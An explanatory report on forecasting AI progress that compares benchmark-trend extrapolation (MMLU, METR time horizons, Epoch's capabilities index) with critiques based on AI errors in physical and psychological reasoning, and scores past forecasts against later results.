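# Forecasting AI from benchmark trends and from errors in physical and psychological reasoning

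## What are the two kinds of evidence?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) get two kinds of evidence from AI systems themselves, in addition to surveys of researchers, prediction markets and estimates of how much computing power companies will buy. The first is the systems' scores on fixed tests, which have risen for years and which forecasters can project forward. The second is the mistakes the systems still make, especially about everyday objects and people, which researchers study to learn how the systems work. Forecasters who look at the rising scores tend to predict rapid progress, while those who look at the mistakes tend to doubt it.

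### Language models and what developers added to them

Most of the dispute concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write, a model repeatedly adds a likely next piece to the text it has so far. Programmers don't write the rules for this. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths, called parameters, can be adjusted. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the word that really followed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which over 100 independent experts contributed, this first stage covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for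 weeks or months. In a second stage, developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters without changing the basic method. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Scaling reduces prediction error with unusual regularity. If *C* is the computing power used in training, the error *L* falls roughly as a power law, *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, so every doubling of *C* multiplies the error by the same factor, 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. (The study comes from the research organisation RAND; language models drafted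 it, and RAND staff directed, checked and revised it.) But *L* measures only how well a model predicts text, and the effect of a given fall in *L* on what the model can do is much less regular.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, whereas the text predictors of 2020 gave the first continuation they produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without this training on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without it answered "sugar cube" and explained at length why that fitted. The reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line and chose the coffee bean. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which is one reason the gains have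 been largest in mathematics and programming.

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory file or a command line, and software that runs it in a loop of planning, acting and looking at the result. GPT-3 could only return text, while an agent can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again. Agents can also fail in new ways. For example, a pop-up advertisement on a website may cause an agent to fail an entire task.

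Reasoning models and agents are changes of method because they rely on a new training procedure or added tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this second stage of training and from extra computing power during use, and less from size alone. The rise in scores since 2020 therefore reflects both scaling and changes of method, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

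### Benchmarks and trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020, that several models had passed 86% by 2024, and that human experts score about 90%. By 2024 MMLU was close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between them. Leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, and researchers then write harder ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the best scores rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro of late 2025.

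Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. Scores on MMLU rose from 44% to 86% in four years, or 10.5 points a year. A straight line at that rate passes 100%, the maximum possible score, in 2025. Forecasting further ahead requires a measure without a maximum. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

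### Questions that people find easy

Critics of forecasts based on benchmark trends have looked mainly for errors in physical and psychological reasoning. Physical reasoning means working out what objects, liquids and bodies will do in ordinary situations. For example, someone who picks up an umbrella that has lain open and upside down through an hour of heavy rain, and holds it over their head, will get drenched. Psychological reasoning, which researchers also call theory of mind, means working out what people believe, want, feel and will do. For example, suppose Ines eats the last biscuit while her brother is out, and puts the closed tin back on the shelf. When he comes home wanting a biscuit, he will look in the tin, because he does not know that it is empty. Hardly anyone has to stop and think to predict either outcome.

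This ease begins early in life. From about two months, infants grasp that objects are solid and hold together, and they look longer, apparently in surprise, when a ball seems to pass through a wall, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on how people perceive living things and minds. Infants also expect people and animals to act efficiently towards goals, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. Theory of mind builds on this expectation and can nest, so that one person reasons about what another believes about a third, as *Human’s Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* stresses. Some evidence suggests that physical reasoning has its own mental resource. In the experiments of *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, people who did well on one physical task also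 did well on quite different ones, and neither spatial ability nor working memory explained the link. Researchers still dispute how rigid the early expectations are. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, found that a little counterevidence on a screen can override them.

The umbrella question is easy for people because of how they develop. A language model without cameras or hands learns about umbrellas from text, and people seldom write down that a full umbrella empties when turned over, because readers already know it. This gives some reason to suspect a gap in what text can teach. It is also a reason not to read too much into how absurd an error seems, because a language model need not acquire abilities in the same order as a child. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the common word "jagged" for the resulting profile,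 in which the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks.

### The two inferences

The simplest inference from benchmarks is that scores will keep rising because they have risen steadily so far. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a perfect benchmark containing every reasoning problem one might set a person. If GPT-2 solved 20% of it and GPT-3 solved 40%, he asked, why should some later GPT not solve all of it? He called this a version of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models of this type get better with scale. The inference also requires that whatever drove the rise continues and that the test measures the ability being forecast, which past scores alone cannot establish. Sarma and colleagues point out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

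The inference from errors runs: the system still makes mistakes no child would make, so something essential is missing. Its best-known advocate is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was answering an earlier post in which Alexander had reported in *My Bet* that a newer model got most of Marcus's test questions right. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that large language models on their own are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world". The short form leaves out the middle of his argument. If a system gives an answer that nobody with a working picture of the situation could give, Marcus takes this as a sign that the system has no such picture. Its correct answers must then come from somewhere else, in his view from patterns in the way people string words together. More data will supply more patterns, and some errors will disappear,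 but new ones of the same sort will turn up on other questions. What counts for him is therefore the error class, a group of mistakes with a common cause, and a single wrong answer to a single question counts for little. He also claims less than his opponents sometimes suppose. The failures are evidence and not proof, he wrote in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

Inferring a missing ability from an error is the weak step in this argument, because an ability that is present but poor can produce the same wrong answer. Alexander tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child is a very small sample, but her result shows that claims about errors "no child would make" need checking, and few people would conclude from her mistakes that she has no picture of the world.

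### Why both can hold today

Optimists and sceptics can both cite the results of a question that spread online in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the original post reported that four well-known assistants all recommended walking. The Romanian news agency Mediafax then reported, in *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, that 42 of 53 models failed at the first attempt and 11 passed, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. Two of the 11 chose driving for the ridiculous reason that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the car does. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the conspicuous number in the question, which leads models to focus on the distance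 and overlook the need to bring the car. Optimists can point to the strong models that passed, while sceptics can reply that those models would fail a newer question.

Larger tests also show both high scores and basic errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in families of four closely related variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. Nearly three quarters of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception.

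Models now trail people by much more on questions about images and video than on written questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 written questions that cover everyday physical and social situations and trick wordings. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from only nine people. A sentence on its website that said people outperform every tested model, and gave the top model's score as 81.9%, is now crossed out. Humanity's Sixth Sense has questions about physical and social situations in images and video. People scored 93.1% on it and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026).

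Two forecasters can accept all of these numbers and still disagree about 2040. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam have a failure rate of about 14% under the strict rule, which could fall in different ways (the rates of decline here are invented). In one possible future, the whole 14% halves every two years. In another, 4 of the 14 percentage points come from a limit that the present method cannot overcome, and the other 10 halve every year.

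| Year | Failures if all of them halve every two years | Failures if 4 points never go away |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 2040 | 0.1% | 4% |

In 2028, the system with the lasting limit looks slightly better than the other, but the difference would be hard to detect with a benchmark of a few hundred questions. By 2040, it fails once in 25 attempts while the other fails about once in a thousand, so only the other is usable without supervision.

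### Present models, the present method, and AI of any kind

Much of the disagreement comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. Tests can measure what current models can do, but the results go out of date within months, as the SimpleBench page shows. Even for this question, test scores need careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores often overstate how useful a system is in real work.

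It is harder to establish what the present method can reach, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Marcus's claim is on this question. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a 2025 article for *Fortune*, he argued that making models bigger had not been enough to reach AGI, and *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* calls for other kinds of AI, with explicit models of the world and of cause and effect. In 2022 he put the chance that AGI needs a shift of method at 90%. Alexander's figures implied 60%, so both thought a shift more likely than not.

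The two sides might still disagree about whether a shift has happened. Marcus wrote at the time that he would count it as a shift if a language model became one component of a larger system with a symbolic memory that it could read and write. Today's agents have memory and tools, though mostly as ordinary text and code, so each side could claim them as support for its view.

What AI can do in 10 to 20 years depends on possible new methods as well as the present one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Alexander's blog, accepts the sceptics' premise about the present method for the sake of argument and asks how long a replacement would take. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating how much longer something will last when one knows only how long it has lasted so far. If *t* years have passed since the last comparable discovery, the chance of waiting more than another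 *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so *t* is nine. That gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Extending the calculation to 2040 gives about 61%.

The rule uses only one fact about AI, a date, and the next big discovery may not be the one that repairs physical or psychological reasoning. But the essay does show that "it is far away" doesn't follow from "language models cannot do it". Among the researchers Sarma and colleagues class as expecting a change of method, most forecasts range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, and the earlier part of that range lies within the 10 to 20 years. Even a system that exists in a laboratory in 2040 may not yet have much effect outside it. American factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into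 higher productivity across the sector, although software spreads much faster than motors did.

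## How is a benchmark trend turned into a forecast?

To turn a record of scores into a forecast, a forecaster must choose a measure, place models on it, and decide how to space its values along a chart's axis. They then fit a curve to the points, extend it, and choose the value that would count as reaching the predicted ability.

The straight line through MMLU scores, which passed 100% in 2025, failed because of the benchmark itself. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so only a model that had memorised the faulty answers could score much above 93%, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). MMLU was also little use for measuring weak models, because GPT-2 scored 32.4% and random guessing gives 25%. Scores on the harder benchmarks that followed are not on the same scale. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's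 Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, gives the example of a forecaster who might have used the speech recognition scores available in 2013 to estimate those of 2015, but could not have used them to predict the rise in reading comprehension that began after 2016. Nobody has yet written questions that would be hard for the systems of 2035, so there is no benchmark on which to forecast their scores.

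METR and Epoch AI have each tried to build a measure that covers many years. METR times how long people take to complete tasks, and Epoch AI combines benchmarks statistically.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Its method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds; one is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a small program of typed commands). Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

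METR measured these lengths by timing professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one success took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length.

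AI models, running as agents, then attempt each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which in the 2025 results was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the curve predicts 20% success on five-hour tasks and 6% on 25-hour tasks.

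The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

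The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Across the leading models of those years, Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The method does not force this regularity on the data, because it estimates the horizons without using the release dates, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

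Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for AI, all the horizons will be too short, which lowers the line without changing its slope. An error in the level also has a limited effect on a forecast. If every horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would remove a little over three doublings, and the line would reach any given value about 23 months later.

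### From seven months to four

METR published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 before. The estimated doubling time depends on the suite and also on the year in which the fit starts (METR gave 95% intervals for only some of the fits, and the last column is arithmetic from the third):

| Fit starts in | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
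|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

For the fit from 2019, METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the fits from 2023 and 2024 compare the two suites better. The line became steeper because the estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose. The estimated horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which can easily happen when researchers add tasks without rigid rules for choosing them.

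The starting year matters even more than the suite. Starting later reveals any recent speed-up but leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in the faster trend for 2024 and early 2025 because they had only seven leading models from that period. Later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives that figure for METR's chart before its November 2026 revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision.

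The intervals around single models are much wider than those around the trend. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. For its successor, Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so it failed too few tasks for METR to locate the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

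The human timings are also least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave this as one reason not to take the 12 hours literally. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to attempt a task that long. METR now marks every measurement above 16 hours made with this suite as unreliable.

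### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, doesn't time anyone. The method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model has one underlying ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The score of a model on a benchmark should then be

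score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known results, which in this study were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The ability is called latent because nobody observes it directly. Two models can be compared without having scores on the same benchmark, as long as other models have scores on both of their benchmarks.

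To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, one of the easier benchmarks, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, it predicts 6% and 33%. The same difference in ability produces a gain of 10 percentage points on one benchmark and 27 on the other, so raw gains aren't comparable across benchmarks. The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

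The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line gave a score of 4.4 for October 2028. To make such scores interpretable, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's time horizons and found that exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the score, gives the horizon in minutes fairly well. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks but only 11 weeks of round-the-clock time, so a forecast in weeks is hard to use without knowing which kind of week it means.

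A single score per model also loses information. Given their general ability, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A weakness in physical reasoning could have little effect on the index if few of its benchmarks test physical reasoning.

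### What ten years of doubling amounts to

Once there is a starting value and a doubling time, extending the line takes one formula. If the horizon is *H*<sub>0</sub> today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

Take a start of 16 hours, the top of METR's reliable range, and count 2,000 hours as a work-year.

| Years ahead | Horizon if *d* = 7 months | Horizon if *d* = 4 months |
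|---|---|---|
| 2 | 172 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 5 | 3 work-years | 262 work-years |
| 10 | about 1,200 work-years | about 8.6 million work-years |

After two years the faster rate gives a horizon six times as long as the slower rate does, and after ten years about 7,400 times as long. Both rates come from published fits to the same kind of data. Even the two ends of the 2025 paper's 95% interval, 166 and 240 days, give ten-year horizons that differ by a factor of about 110.

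The doubling time affects the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon much less than it affects the horizon forecast for a given date. The time needed to grow from a horizon of *H*<sub>0</sub> to *H* is *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*H*<sub>0</sub>), which is proportional to the doubling time *d*. From 16 hours, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 24 months away at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. A work-year is 49 or 28 months away. The two rates therefore give dates a year or two apart for these horizons, but their forecasts of the horizon in 2036 differ too much to be of much use.

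The ten-year figures also raise a problem with the unit, whatever the rate. No one can work for 1,200 years, so people complete projects of that size by dividing the work, and the total depends on how well they divide it. METR tries to keep divisible work out of its measure, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. No person or team has ever done a single coherent task of 8.6 million work-years, so there is no human time to compare it with. The hours are real measurements up to about a day, reasonable estimates for some way beyond that, and only the formula's output at the far end.

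They also depend on who does the work. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to its software as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times. The same models would have had much shorter horizons if these were based on the maintainers' times.

An exponential trend can also underestimate future progress. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, because there might be no task length at which its success rate fell to one half. An exponential has a finite value on every date, so extrapolating one would never predict such a system.

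Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month on software tasks. They chose a month because, they argued, a new employee begins to be useful after about that long, and work such as writing a large application would fit within it. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, and dates as early as 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. The interval covers noise in the tasks, runs and models. It leaves out a change in the trend and the differences between test tasks and real ones, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder*, a 2026 study of the software business, makes similar forecasts for a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. It resamples the models 10,000 times to draw its bands, and warns that they show only variation between models. A narrow band can make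 a forecast look certain, but it measures only how closely past models followed the trend line.

### How the axis creates or removes an acceleration

Whether progress seems to be speeding up depends partly on the scale of the axis. Lee lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On an axis marked in hours, the curve is almost flat and then rises steeply, because the first 21 months add 36 minutes and the last six add nine hours. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, most of the bend disappears. The doubling time still shortens from about six months to three, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that Lee thinks the latest speed-up could be due to chance.

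On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a constant gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that grows 7.6 times every year, so one forecaster could call the same models' progress steady and another could call it explosive. The data determine how the models rank, but the designer of the scale chooses the spacing between them. Changing that spacing can bend a straight trend line upwards or downwards without changing the ranking.

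Changing the axis can also remove an apparent slowdown. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Gains of about two points a year look like stagnation after GPT-4's gain of more than 40 points over GPT-3. But if 93.5% is the highest score a model can earn from sound questions, the remaining gaps are 7.1, 4.8 and 3.3 points, each about a third smaller than the last. Differences this small may be partly noise, but the limit on achievable scores contributes as much to the apparent stagnation as the models do.

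The logarithm of human time is a convenient axis, but using it also affects the apparent trend. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The progress from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the easier range, so it is smaller relative to later progress when measured by difficulty. This somewhat strengthens the case that progress has accelerated since 2024.

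The choice of models and comparison period can matter as much as the choice of axis. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on access to internal data. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

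OpenAI reported that its version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster, rather than twice as fast. All these comparisons assume that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. That assumption comes from the S-shaped formula, not from anything the points measure in the world.

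### From a score to an ability

A benchmark's average score can rise smoothly even when performance on each task changes suddenly. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and models fail each one completely until some date and then always solve it. If those dates are evenly spread, the average score climbs in a straight line. A forecaster can extend that line to predict when the score will reach 60%, but the line doesn't show which task models will solve next.

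In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models had done no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called such abilities emergent and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted them. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten digits are right, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 60% to 80% to 99%. Its chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 0.6% to 11% to 90%. Giving credit for each correct digit would show a gradual improvement instead.

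The reply helps explain the jumps, but to predict one, a forecaster would need to know beforehand which quantity was rising smoothly and how many steps had to be right at once. People who use a calculator want the whole sum to be correct, so for them the ability really does appear late and suddenly.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases a broader objection to trend forecasts on the same difficulty. It accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word. Developers can project perplexity forward, but no one could have worked out from a perplexity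 value how well a model would play chess without building the model and having it play. OpenAI published its own perplexity trend in November 2026 and proposed it as a measure for pacing development, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. The objection matters less for that purpose, because people can agree to slow the change in perplexity without knowing which abilities each value corresponds to.

Time horizons partly answer the objection. "Software tasks that take a person a month" describes an ability in a way that a perplexity value or 4.4 units does not. But the description holds only for tasks like those in the suite. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The ECI is less closely tied to any particular ability. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the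 index in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that had gone into METR's tasks but called the chart's premise flawed, objecting in particular to rating a problem's difficulty by how long an expert needs to solve it. The philosopher Toby Ord finds the trend striking and thinks it measures something real, but in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) he describes two kinds of tasks that don't fit this rating. AI systems quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, and they have failed at some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that take people almost no time. The question about the upturned umbrella is of the second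 kind. People can answer it in a second or two, so a model with a one-month horizon should find it trivial, but METR's suite consists of software tasks and can't show whether it does.

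## How accurate have trend forecasts of AI been so far?

Most of the scored forecasts of benchmark results have underestimated the pace of progress, including several made by extending a trend line, though one of the best known overestimated it. The oldest detailed forecasts date from about 2020, so nobody can yet score them over ten years.

### METR's line and the models that followed

METR announced its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, which had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. We can predict the time horizon at any later date by extending the trend from that model. We can make a second prediction from the faster recent trend, in which METR had less confidence, by rounding its doubling time to four months.

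Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Doubling every seven months would give it a horizon of 2.4 hours, and doubling every four months would give 4.8 hours. METR measured about 4.8 hours on the original task suite. The intervals are several hours wide, so the close match with the four-month forecast is partly luck, but the seven-month forecast was clearly too low.

When Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the two rates predicted horizons of about 3 and 7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The comparison is complicated by METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 the month before, but that switch raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 by only about 11%. Even if it raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, Opus 4.6 would still have a horizon of nearly 8 hours on the old suite.

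The November 2026 revision added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week and that the latest doubling time is 3.6 months. Astra came out 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For that date, the slower rate predicted a horizon of 6 hours and the faster one 24 hours. If a work week means 40 hours, both predictions were too low, although the work-week figure is rounded, second-hand and from yet another task suite.

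The seven-month rate was an average over six years, and progress sped up towards the end of that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, though the data were too limited to rule one out. METR's suite consists mostly of the kinds of tasks on which progress sped up, so the miss is only weak evidence of how accurate a trend line for other abilities would have been.

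### Forecasters who used the line

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the leading 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon, assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the trend had sped up.

Then came Opus 4.6. It solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. Within weeks, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also worked out what other doubling times would have given her in January, again starting from five hours:

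| Data used for the doubling time | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She concluded that she should have used only the latest year. If the work week reported for Astra is comparable, the outcome so far is close to the middle row and to her original 80th percentile. It is well short of 100 hours, so her correction may have gone too far.

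Forecasts based only on the latest year of data would also have been badly wrong in 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about five minutes on the original suite, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of nine. Extending that trend to February 2025 would have given about 13 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after GPT-4o, had a horizon of 18 minutes, and the same method would then have given about 35. The actual horizon in February 2025 was about 60 minutes. Using a short window makes a forecast reflect a change of pace sooner, but also lets a single model change the forecast almost threefold.

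Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, used the same trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025) to predict that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours of task length in February, a few months early. It is less clear how far that counts as a day's autonomous work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

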